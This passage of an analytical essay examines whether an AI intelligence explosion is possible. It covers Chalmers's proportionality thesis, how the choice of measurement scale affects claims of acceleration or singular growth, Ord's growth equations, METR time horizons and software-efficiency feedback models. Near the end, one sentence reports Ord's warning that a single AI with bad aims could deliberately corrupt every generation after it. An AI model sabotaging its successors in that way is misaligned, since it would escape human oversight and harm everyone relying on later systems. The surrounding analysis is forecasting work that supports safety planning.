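So far the argument assumes that intelligence exists and that people can measure it. Chalmers recognises that many people doubt this, so he gives a second version that uses only specific abilities. This version needs a self-amplifying ability G, meaning that increases in G go along with proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with G. Humans must be able to create systems with more G than they have. G must also be correlated with another ability, H, that people care about, so that large enough increases in G bring increases in H.

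For example, G could be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people write a program that is better at programming than they are, it can write one that is better still. If better programmers also tend to be better at reasoning, or can build systems that are, then reasoning will explode along with programming.

This version is better because people who think intelligence is just a loose name for many abilities can accept it. It requires only that one of those abilities help a system build successors with more of that ability. It also makes clear that how much an explosion would matter depends on what correlates with G. Chalmers thinks a correlation with scientific ability is more plausible than one with happiness. But G doesn't have to make a system happy, as long as it helps the system build happy successors. Similarly, a system that was bad at everything except AI research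 could build one that was good at diplomacy.

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a blog post that follows Chalmers here, therefore calls the debate over whether general intelligence exists a red herring. That seems right if the debate is about whether one ability underlies all the others. But people who set aside the question of general intelligence may still need a scale.

### Where the scale comes back in

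The word "proportionate" is still there in the definition of a self-amplifying ability. Chalmers's formal version shows exactly what it requires. He assigns each system x a positive number G(x), which is higher when the system has more of the ability. He then defines G′(x) as the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates. For the ability to be self-amplifying, humans must be able to create a system with more G than their own, and for any two systems a and b in the resulting line of descent with G(a) > G(b),

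$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)}\;\geq\;\frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

So if one system is 20% better at programming than another, the best programmer it can create must be at least 20% better than the best one the other can create. Suppose human programming ability is 100 and people create a system with an ability of 120. That system can create one with at least 144, which can create one with at least 172.8. After 26 generations, programming ability is more than 100 times the human level.

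But Chalmers's definition of a measure requires only that higher numbers mean more of the ability, though he mentions that one might also require the numbers to match degrees of ability in some further sense. Someone could therefore score the same systems 100, 120, 130, 135 and so on, halving the gap each time. The order is the same, and each system still creates a better one. But a 20% improvement is now followed by one of about 8%, so the inequality fails, and no system in the series ever reaches 140. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled one, but replies that we should consider only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. That may work for comparing a mouse with a human, but people have few intuitions about whether one superhuman programmer is 20% better than another.

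The correlation between G and H requires much less. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it. This doesn't involve ratios, so being able to rank levels of each ability is nearly enough.

Perhaps a defender could do without the proportionality thesis by picking a specific level of ability for AI to reach. In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. If a finite chain of systems starts with humans and ends with such a being, and each system can build the next, then AI can get far beyond humans, and nobody has to say how much better each system is than the last. But the proportionality thesis was supposed to show that the chain gets that far. Without it, the defender needs another reason to think so, because a chain could stop short of such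 a being even if each system is better than the last.

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit of intelligence. Even if the limit is far off, there might be no path from human intelligence to anything much higher, just as a climber who only walks uphill can get stuck on a small peak. He replies that designers can also jump to a distant area that looks promising, and that they have a great many possible directions to try. These points make a long chain of increases in intelligence plausible without any numbers, but they fall well short of proving it.

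### What would be exploding?

Hutter complains that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper discussion of what intelligence is. He argues that we could show that various abilities might explode without learning what a society of ultraintelligent beings would be like, or whether anyone would notice the explosion. A very advanced society would probably compress its information to save space, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Outside observers might therefore see only noise, and Hutter asks what it would mean to them for intelligence to have exploded.

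Chalmers agrees that outsiders probably couldn't observe the whole process. He expects insiders to notice it, because some things around them wouldn't speed up and because better methods would make a qualitative difference. He also suggests distinguishing improvements in speed from improvements in method, and stipulating which count as increases in intelligence.

This is a reasonable answer as long as people remember what they have stipulated. If G is programming ability, the argument supports an explosion in programming ability, and whether anything else explodes depends on how it correlates with programming ability. Hutter's complaint is about completeness. He does not claim that talk of an explosion is meaningless, and he mostly agrees with Chalmers's analysis. Chalmers counts him as one of only four commentators who wholeheartedly endorse the singularity.

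The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. His reply counters the charge that the claim is trivial, but a human-centred measure could still be unreliable far above the human range, just as the clay pieces Josiah Wedgwood used to measure kiln temperatures gave unreliable readings at high heat.

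According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), one of the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections is that people predict an increasingly rapid development of intelligence when it isn't clear how to measure intelligence. This objection is stronger against "increasingly rapid" than against "far beyond humans", just as the alcohol thermometer made it hard to judge the pace of warming, though not to tell that a furnace was hot.

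Walsh also objects that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at that task. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy replies that Chalmers's proof assumes the proportionality thesis, which connects the two abilities. This reply identifies the assumption Walsh has to reject, but gives him no reason to accept it.

### One ability or a bundle?

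The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection through a parody, "The Betterness Explosion" (2011). Suppose someone discovered a general theory of how to make anything better and used it to improve himself, including his ability to develop such theories. After a few rounds he would be better at business, politics and war, and might end up ruling the world. This sounds silly because no such theory exists. Hanson thinks "intelligence" likewise covers many separate mental improvements, so nobody should expect a single discovery to produce them all. A CSPI podcast episode with Hanson as a guest, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, borrowed the parody's title more than a decade later.

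His critics answer that the comparison is unfair because better tea and better cars have no common mechanism, while many kinds of thinking might. Someone with a better memory, for example, has an advantage in law, chemistry and chess. People can investigate whether AI systems have such common mechanisms and how much room there is to improve them.

Even if Hanson is right about the bundle, there could still be an explosion. An economy grows through thousands of unrelated improvements, and AI systems could make thousands of unrelated improvements to AI. His objection counts most against what he calls a local explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his scenario, in which one AI and a small team start with tiny resources, find a big innovation in the AI's design and quickly pull ahead. If there are only many small innovations, the world's other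 researchers will probably find most of them, and no single team will get so far ahead.

A teacher at a talk in Berkeley gave Chalmers another parody. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. These include teaching teachers, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, and it doesn't seem convincing. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and that human brains limit what any teacher can achieve. A defender of Good's argument can say that AI design is different because designers can replace the machine's "brain". But that is a claim about AI, and it doesn't follow from the argument's form or from a definition of intelligence.

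### Which quantity, and is there evidence that it grows?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) largely sets definitions aside. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense and that AI may approach the human level, but he objects to the claims about growth. He understands a singularity hypothesis as the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a sharp break in human history. He thinks that such claims need very strong evidence, and that defenders haven't supplied it.

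Thorstad asks for a definition at only one point. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad says that anyone who believes this must explain what notion of intelligence makes it true, and why intelligence in that sense would bring proportional gains in the ability to design AI. These demands are fair, but they are hard to meet together. People can easily find a quantity that has grown 33 million times, but the easier it is to find, the less likely it is to be the one that makes a system better at designing AI.

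His own evidence also depends on the choice of scale, because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. He cites research which found that exponential increases in computing power led to only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, and he invites defenders to suggest a measure that grows exponentially. They can do so for chess and Go, because a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This doesn't save the argument for an explosion, since nobody has shown that the odds of winning at chess are proportional to the ability to design AI.

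Thorstad also attacks Chalmers's main support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that relatively small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average human designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. It also isn't obvious that the difference in design ability was small, since Turing's achievements are evidence that it was large.

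Chalmers's example works only if the difference between the designers is small compared with the difference between the designs. Without a scale for either, people can call both differences large, and the example no longer supports proportionality. Part of Thorstad's case against proportionality avoids this problem because it rests on things people can count. For instance, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Drugs aren't AI systems, but people can gather this kind of evidence about diminishing returns without defining intelligence.

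### How far the qualitative argument goes

The argument can support the claim that AI systems will end up far beyond humans through research they do themselves. That claim requires a rough understanding of intellectual work, a partial ordering of systems and a landmark well above the human level. People already have all three. The claim is meaningful without a ratio scale, and it may well be true. Its weak point is that a chain of improvements might not reach the landmark, which depends on how AI research turns out.

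A qualitative argument can also support a claim that the rise will be fast, if "fast" means that AI will pass a certain landmark within a certain number of years, which we can check with just a calendar. Chalmers supports his "soon after" with a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

A ranking of AI systems can't show that the rise in intelligence will accelerate, because comparing one year's gain with another's takes at least an interval scale. It also can't show that growth will be singular. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, singular growth would require the gains to compound infinitely many times within a finite period, and even a complete ranking couldn't establish that.

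## Does the choice of scale decide whether there is an explosion?

Whether AI progress is accelerating can depend entirely on the scale used to measure capability. The claim that growth will be singular, the most extreme of the three claims about an explosion, depends much less on the scale. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, shows this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* with equations that relate AI's capability to its rate of improvement.

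### Growth equations

Let A be any capability measure, meaning a number that stands for how capable an AI system is. If AI does the research, the speed at which A rises depends on A itself. Economists often write this kind of feedback as

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{r}$$

The left side is the speed at which A rises, k is a positive constant, and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress. If r is 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast. The value of r also determines how long each doubling of A takes compared with the one before:

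| r | Each doubling takes | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | a straight line |
| ½ | 1.41 times as long | faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | the same time | exponential |
| 1½ | 0.71 times as long | singular |
| 2 | half as long | singular |

Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year. The next takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so A passes every finite level within that time. If r is 1½, this takes about 3.4 years.

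In this equation, any growth that is faster than exponential is singular. The same is true of the model of AI research that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds from similar equations, where sustained acceleration and singular growth always come together. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of raising A to a power. He replaces $kA^r$ with any function f(A) that stays positive, and works out how long A takes to rise from its starting value $A_0$ to infinity:

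$$t^{*}=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{f(A)}\,dA$$

A driver can work out how long a journey will take by dividing the length of each short stretch of road by the car's speed on it and adding up the results. Here each small gain in A is a stretch of an endless road, and f(A) is the speed. Growth is singular if the total time is finite; otherwise, A never becomes infinite.

The function A ln A, where ln is the natural logarithm, falls just short of producing a singularity. A takes the same time to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. This growth overtakes every exponential, but A never reaches infinity in a finite time because each squaring takes equally long. If f(A) is A(ln A)² instead, each squaring takes half as long as the last, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought A ln A more plausible than the equations with a singularity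 because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### What survives a change of scale

The same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. If A doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. The odds of winning at chess and Elo ratings are related in this way.

Two scales can even disagree about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Ord mentions a measure that rises as t¹⁰, so that its logarithm rises as 10 ln t:

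| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t¹⁰ | 1 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 ln t | 0 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 13.9 |

The yearly gains get larger in the first row and smaller in the second, so people studying the same systems would report that AI was accelerating if they used the first row and slowing down if they used the second. Walsh's objection about measurement, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports it, includes this problem. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), if effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) keeps growing exponentially, the capabilities of leading AI systems could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

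Whether growth is super-exponential also depends on the scale. A measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on follows roughly $e^{0.05t^2}$, which eventually overtakes every exponential. The logarithm of that measure is $0.05t^2$, which is only quadratic and so eventually falls behind any growing exponential.

Singular growth is different because, as Ord points out, "similar" measures must agree about it. He calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If one measure passes every finite level before some date, it grows without bound by that date, so any similar measure must too.

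Setting r to 2, k to 1 and the starting value to 1 gives A = 1/(1 − t), which is singular at t = 1. The table follows this measure and two others that rank the systems identically:

| t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ln A | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 1 − 1/A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The second row also passes every finite number before t = 1, but most of its rise comes at the very end. If t is in years, ln A reaches 10 about 24 minutes before the end of the year and 20 less than a tenth of a second before it. The third row is t itself, so it rises at a constant speed and equals 1 at t = 1.

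Someone looking for singular growth therefore has to decide whether the scale has an upper limit, but doesn't have to choose between A and ln A. A ranking can't settle whether there is a limit, because all three rows give the same ranking. In Stevens's terms, a change of scale is permissible here if it preserves the order and keeps an unbounded scale unbounded. A claim of singular growth thus needs more than an ordering but much less than a ratio scale.

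The exact value of r depends on the scale used to measure technology. Tadepalli notes that the level of technology in such models "has no natural units", so we can use A² in place of A. If r was 2 on the old scale, it is 1½ on the new one, and if we use the square root of A instead, it is 3. But replacing A with a positive power of A never moves r from above 1 to below 1.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) suggests measuring AI by the performance of computer processors, and accepts that this measure doesn't correlate perfectly with actual intelligence. It argues that this matters less for singular models, because their implications carry over to other measures. But they carry over only to measures that are similar in Ord's sense, and processor performance and intelligence may not be. With unlimited computing power, a program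 could play perfect chess but might still write mediocre novels. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems where a computer can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Effective compute could then go to infinity while AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

### Artefacts of measurement

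The first and third rows of the table could describe an ordinary machine. Suppose an AI system does short tasks, such as sorting customers' letters, and let A be the average number of tasks per failure. The system fails at one letter in ten at t = 0.9 and one in a hundred at t = 0.99. The third row is then the share of letters it sorts correctly. At t = 1 it stops making mistakes, so A becomes infinite, even though the only change is that every letter is now sorted correctly.

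Ord's own example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. He compares it to a problem in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that a better choice of coordinates would remove this infinity, though no choice could remove the one at the centre. Ord uses the physicists' terms for the two kinds of infinity. The first, which the perfect letter sorter has reached, is a coordinate singularity, and the second is an essential singularity.

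He gives the same warning about time horizons, a popular measure of AI progress from the research nonprofit METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This resembles a time between failures. If a system has a fixed 10% chance of ruining a task in each hour's worth of work, its 50% time horizon is about 6.6 hours. At 1% it is 69 hours, and at 0.1% it is 693 hours. As the chance of failure falls to zero, the time horizon goes to infinity.

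An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kind of work METR tests for any length of time without failing, which would be an extraordinary achievement. But according to Ord, it might still be unable to learn continually or come up with original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. He also doubts that perfect reliability would greatly shorten the time AI needs to build its successor, because a reliable system isn't necessarily a fast one.

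One way to recognise a singularity that is an artefact of the scale is to check whether the system could still improve after the supposed date. For example, a machine that sorts letters perfectly could still learn to answer them.

### Hutter's ceiling

Marcus Hutter had used the same pair of scales in 2012. He imagines a world that consists only of chess. Examining every possible continuation to the end of the game would give perfect play, although no real computer could do it. Hutter gives the perfect player an intelligence of 1 and supposes that the best program at time t has intelligence t, so its score rises steadily toward 1. On the other scale, intelligence is 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, and the best program's score goes to infinity at t = 1.

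Hutter thinks this would be a mathematical singularity without a real intelligence explosion. He prefers the original scale, on which a program that gains 0.001 becomes only a tiny bit more intelligent. But whether that gain is tiny depends on what the score measures. If it were the share of positions in which the program finds the best move, going from 0.500 to 0.501 would hardly matter, while going from 0.998 to 0.999 would halve the program's mistakes. His conclusion about chess is still stronger than his reason for it, because a perfect player has nothing left to learn about chess, whatever the scale.

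It is harder to say whether the whole world is like chess in this respect. The measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, based on its weighted results across all computable environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems could approach that score but never reach it. Hutter says that, at face value, this upper limit would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

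Hutter adds that people may be far below the upper limit on intelligence, in which case AI could become vastly more intelligent than they are before reaching it. He believes this is likelier, but admits he can't rule out that people are already close to the best possible achievers of goals.

A small gain near the ceiling could also have large effects. Hutter compares this to races in which a split second decides who wins everything, but concedes that the analogy is weak. Long tasks are a better comparison because small error rates add up over many steps. If any mistake ruins a job of 1,000 steps, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about one such job in 23,000, while a system that gets each step right 99.99% of the time will finish about 90% of them. An employer would consider the first system useless and the second excellent, even though their per-step accuracy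 differs by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

So a ceiling rules out infinite intelligence but not an intelligence explosion. Hutter defines an intelligence explosion as rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, and uses "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. If people scored 0.01 and AI rose from there to 0.9 within a month, that would be an explosion by his definition.

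### A scale on which every AI is below its maker

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Allen Alexander (2019) proposed a measure that seems to rule out even a single step of an explosion. It uses ordinal numbers, which continue beyond the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω (omega), then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. An AI that gained one point per generation forever would pass every whole number but never reach ω. Alexander considers this an advantage. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing better and better assistants, each less intelligent than itself. If intelligence were a whole number and every new assistant scored at least a point more than the last, the assistants would eventually overtake the master, but with ordinals they can keep improving forever without doing so.

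His agents do nothing except list mathematical truths, in an empty room, forever. To score them, he uses programs that stand for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the second program stands for 2. A program that prints all the programs in this series, one after another without end, stands for ω. In general, each valid program stands for the smallest ordinal above those of the programs it prints. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs it knows to be valid. (Alexander argues that naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity and an ability to generalise, since each method eventually runs out and the agent has to invent another.)

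Suppose that X designs Y, knows Y's code, and knows that Y never asserts a mathematical falsehood. X can write a program that prints every valid program Y would ever list. Because X knows that everything it prints is valid, X also knows that this new program is valid. The new program stands for a larger ordinal than anything on Y's list, so X is more intelligent than Y. If Y designs Z under the same conditions, Z is less intelligent than Y. This series must end, because ordinals can't decrease forever. Even a step down from ω lands on some whole number, and from there only finitely many steps remain.

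Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, though he says only that an explosion is not a foregone conclusion. The proof isn't in doubt, but it tells us little about real AI because its agents are so idealised. They know every logical consequence of what they know, and they have unlimited time. A programmer who writes a chess program knows its code and, given eternity, could work out by hand every move it would make, but in practice it beats her every time. In a follow-up, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) accepts that the child may be faster and better at solving problems than its parent, and that the parent may be unable in practice to simulate it. He adds that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. An AI could therefore build a successor that outdid it at science, business and war but scored lower on this scale.

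The condition about truthfulness is also hard to meet. Engineers who train a neural network have all its code but can't prove that it will never assert a mathematical falsehood, and an AI that trained its own successor might not be able to either. The theorem doesn't apply if the designer merely hopes that its creation is reliable.

Alexander found another way around this limit. If two AI systems each write part of a successor and keep that part secret from the other, neither knows the whole code, and the successor could be more intelligent than both. But if a single system created both AI systems and could work out the successor's code and truthfulness, the successor would still be less intelligent than their creator.

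One of his results doesn't depend on accepting his measure: there can be no infinite series of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. But an explosion doesn't need an infinite series. In Chalmers's example, 26 rounds of 20% improvement were enough for a hundredfold rise, and a finite series can be much longer than that.

### What data can show

Ord argues that plotting AI progress over several years and seeing which equation fits can't establish whether growth is singular, unless people already have strong reasons to believe in a particular type of equation. The integral that gives the date of a singularity covers every level of A up to infinity, while data cover only the levels AI has already reached. Suppose researchers find that f(A) equals A² at every level up to a million. Those measurements are consistent with f(A) continuing as A², which would make growth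 singular. They are also consistent with f(A) following 1,000,000 × A above a million, which would meet the earlier curve without a gap and make growth exponential from then on.

Measurement noise also makes it hard to tell exponential growth from a singularity when the feedback is close to the borderline. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1, r = 1 gives exponential growth, while r = 1.001 gives a singularity at t = 1,000. By t = 10, the exponential has reached about 22,000 and the other curve about 23,200, a 5% difference that no present test of AI is accurate enough to detect.

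The same data can also fit a curve that levels off. METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises ever faster until a turning point and then flattens, to METR's figures for the 15 systems that were the best of their time. In this fit, the turning point had already passed in June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for the S-shaped curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

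That comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, because Ge and colleagues fitted the time horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this means the two curves aren't directly comparable. If error is measured in hours, the few systems with the longest horizons dominate the result, while on a logarithmic scale, missing by a factor of two counts equally for an early system and a recent one. The choice of scale therefore affects both what the curve looks like and which curve seems to fit better. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either alternative. Eight months later, Tadepalli still gave a doubling time of four to seven months.

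The points on the graph also depend on modelling choices. METR infers each time horizon from a system's successes and failures by assuming a particular relationship between a task's length and the chance of completing it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits a different statistical model to METR's public data and reports that this model predicts success on the tasks better overall.

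Measurements can still change how likely an explosion seems. Ord treats feedback stronger than r = 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and weaker feedback as evidence against one. He also recommends checking whether the feedback is getting stronger or weaker, and how much people or AI systems could shorten each round of the loop.

### The time each cycle takes

The equations so far describe progress as continuous, but each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. An AI system has to design, train and deploy its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

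Suppose every cycle takes a month and squares A, which starts at 10. After a year, A is a 1 followed by 4,096 zeros, which is still finite, as A will be after any number of years. Now suppose instead that each cycle adds 1 to A but takes half as long as the one before. If the first cycle takes a month, infinitely many cycles fit into two months, and A passes every finite number in that time. This second process has a singularity, even though it adds only 1 per cycle, because its cycles keep getting shorter.

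A shrinking doubling time can therefore mislead people. In the example with monthly squaring, A takes about nine days to double during the first month and about six minutes during the twelfth, and the doubling time keeps falling toward zero, but there is never a singularity.

Ord proves that growth by cycles is singular if and only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time and the gains add up to more than any finite number. Cycles that keep getting shorter don't guarantee this. If they last 1 month, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their lengths approach zero but their total exceeds any limit, so growth isn't singular.

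Gains that halve each time, the case that worried Chalmers, can fail the other condition. In Walsh's version, from *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a system's intelligence rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, so it never more than doubles. But someone could rescore these systems as 1/(2 − A), where A is the original score, and the new scores would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without bound. Whether the gains satisfy Ord's condition therefore depends on whether the scale has an upper limit, while the condition on time can be checked with just a clock.

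This is why a minimum cycle time is such a powerful obstacle. If no cycle can take less than an hour, at most 8,760 of them fit into a year. As long as the measure gives every possible system a finite number, the best system at the end of the year has a finite number too, and no renumbering with finite values can change that. (Mean time between failures escapes this argument, because it gives a perfect system an infinite score. A single ordinary cycle could take a system from one failure in a million tasks to none.)

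Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. An AI might take seconds to rewrite the software around its model, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He expects that if AI repeatedly improved only the parts that take seconds, it would soon exhaust the gains there.

He thinks a rise in several phases is quite plausible. As AI takes over more of the research, research cycles would get shorter and growth would be super-exponential. Once the cycles can hardly get any shorter, growth would continue at a very fast but constant percentage rate, then level off as AI approaches some limit. *From AGI to ASI* also expects obstacles to slow super-exponential growth long before any singularity, making the whole curve S-shaped.

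Such a rise could still transform the world. Suppose people need a year to produce each generation of AI, and AI systems eventually need only a week. There would then be 52 generations in a year instead of one. If each were 20% better than the last on some measure, that measure would rise about 13,000-fold in the year, even though the growth would be purely exponential. Choosing a different measure could change the 13,000 but not the number of generations. Safety researchers and governments might have a year to respond to changes that would once have taken half a century. Ord also warns that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every generation after it.

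## What can be measured in place of intelligence?

Recent models of an intelligence explosion mostly use research labour (the amount of research that people or AI systems do) and how efficiently AI software uses computers, rather than intelligence. Both quantities have a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful for each.

### Counting researchers

Suppose an AI system can do AI research as well as a human, and a data centre can run 1,000 copies of it. If someone finds a way to run the system on half the computing power, the same data centre can run 2,000 copies. A 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* analyses, builds a feedback loop from this fact. AI labour L is computing power H multiplied by efficiency A:

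$$L=HA$$

AI labour then does the research that raises efficiency. For this step the model uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for technology in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ is the exponent introduced earlier for duplicated work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. With a fixed number of researchers, this equation doesn't produce even exponential growth. But if the researchers are AI systems, HA can replace L:

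$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta H^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This has the same form as the growth equation in the previous section. Even if the number of computers stays fixed, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers then speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the balance with a simplified example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. After a certain number of papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two systems, then four, and so on.

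| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Time needed | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Time needed | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months if the pattern continued forever.

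Eth and Davidson summarise the balance in one number, the return to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. It corresponds to λ/β in the equation, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. (They call it r, but it isn't the exponent r of the previous section.) If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 3, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in a little under a year, so progress could be alarmingly fast even while slowing down.

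### Is the return above 1?

People can estimate the return before AI does any of the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown. Eth and Davidson collect these estimates, most of them from the research institute Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best use of limited resources | 1.1 |
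| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson calculated the last figure themselves, and they advise being especially cautious with it. They divided the median yearly improvement of algorithms on large problems (28%) by the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees (about 7%). They consider image recognition the most relevant field in the table, but the plausible range for its estimate is 0.8 to 2.4.

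They then raise the figures, because the estimates mostly leave out entirely new capabilities and the improvements that developers make after training a model. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Finally, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing, and in their scenario the hardware stays fixed.

The main dispute is over that last adjustment. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson also respond to the objection that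 training a new model takes months. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they argue, a company can use a factor of 3 to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model bigger.

These replies assume that a better algorithm helps at whatever scale people use it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite research suggesting that many past improvements helped mainly very large models. To show why this matters, they give an extreme case in which capability is

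$$\min(A,T)\times T$$

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. In a world like this, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would run out of useful discoveries, although the historical record would have looked excellent while the supply was growing.

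Nobody has settled how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate this from changes in wages and computing prices was inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put a lot of probability on returns above 1, but their estimates for image recognition, trial-and-error learning and language models range from below 1 to above it. They add that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show whether returns, the number that matters in the model, are above or below 1.

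### An explosion of efficiency

Ord calls this kind of growth a labour explosion and says that an intelligence explosion would still need its own model. A data centre that went from a thousand copies of a competent researcher to a billion would have undergone a labour explosion even if the copies became no cleverer.

He also defends the model, arguing that AI systems that could make themselves cheaper to run could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and that the fastest route presumably combines the two. A model that allows only cost reductions therefore gives something like a lower bound on what might happen.

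The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the model being right about efficiency. If a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the research, the model overstates even the growth in efficiency, and its forecast isn't a lower bound. Even if the model is right, it gives a lower bound on research labour. That would also be a lower bound on intelligence only if enough ordinary researchers could do whatever a more intelligent one could, and the earlier example of dogs and prime numbers shows that this isn't always true.

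Eth and Davidson try to account for capability by counting a new capability as one doubling of software if it increases the AI's intellectual output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This is the same as the "work of two" definition, so it gives no figure for a system with an idea that no number of copies would have had.

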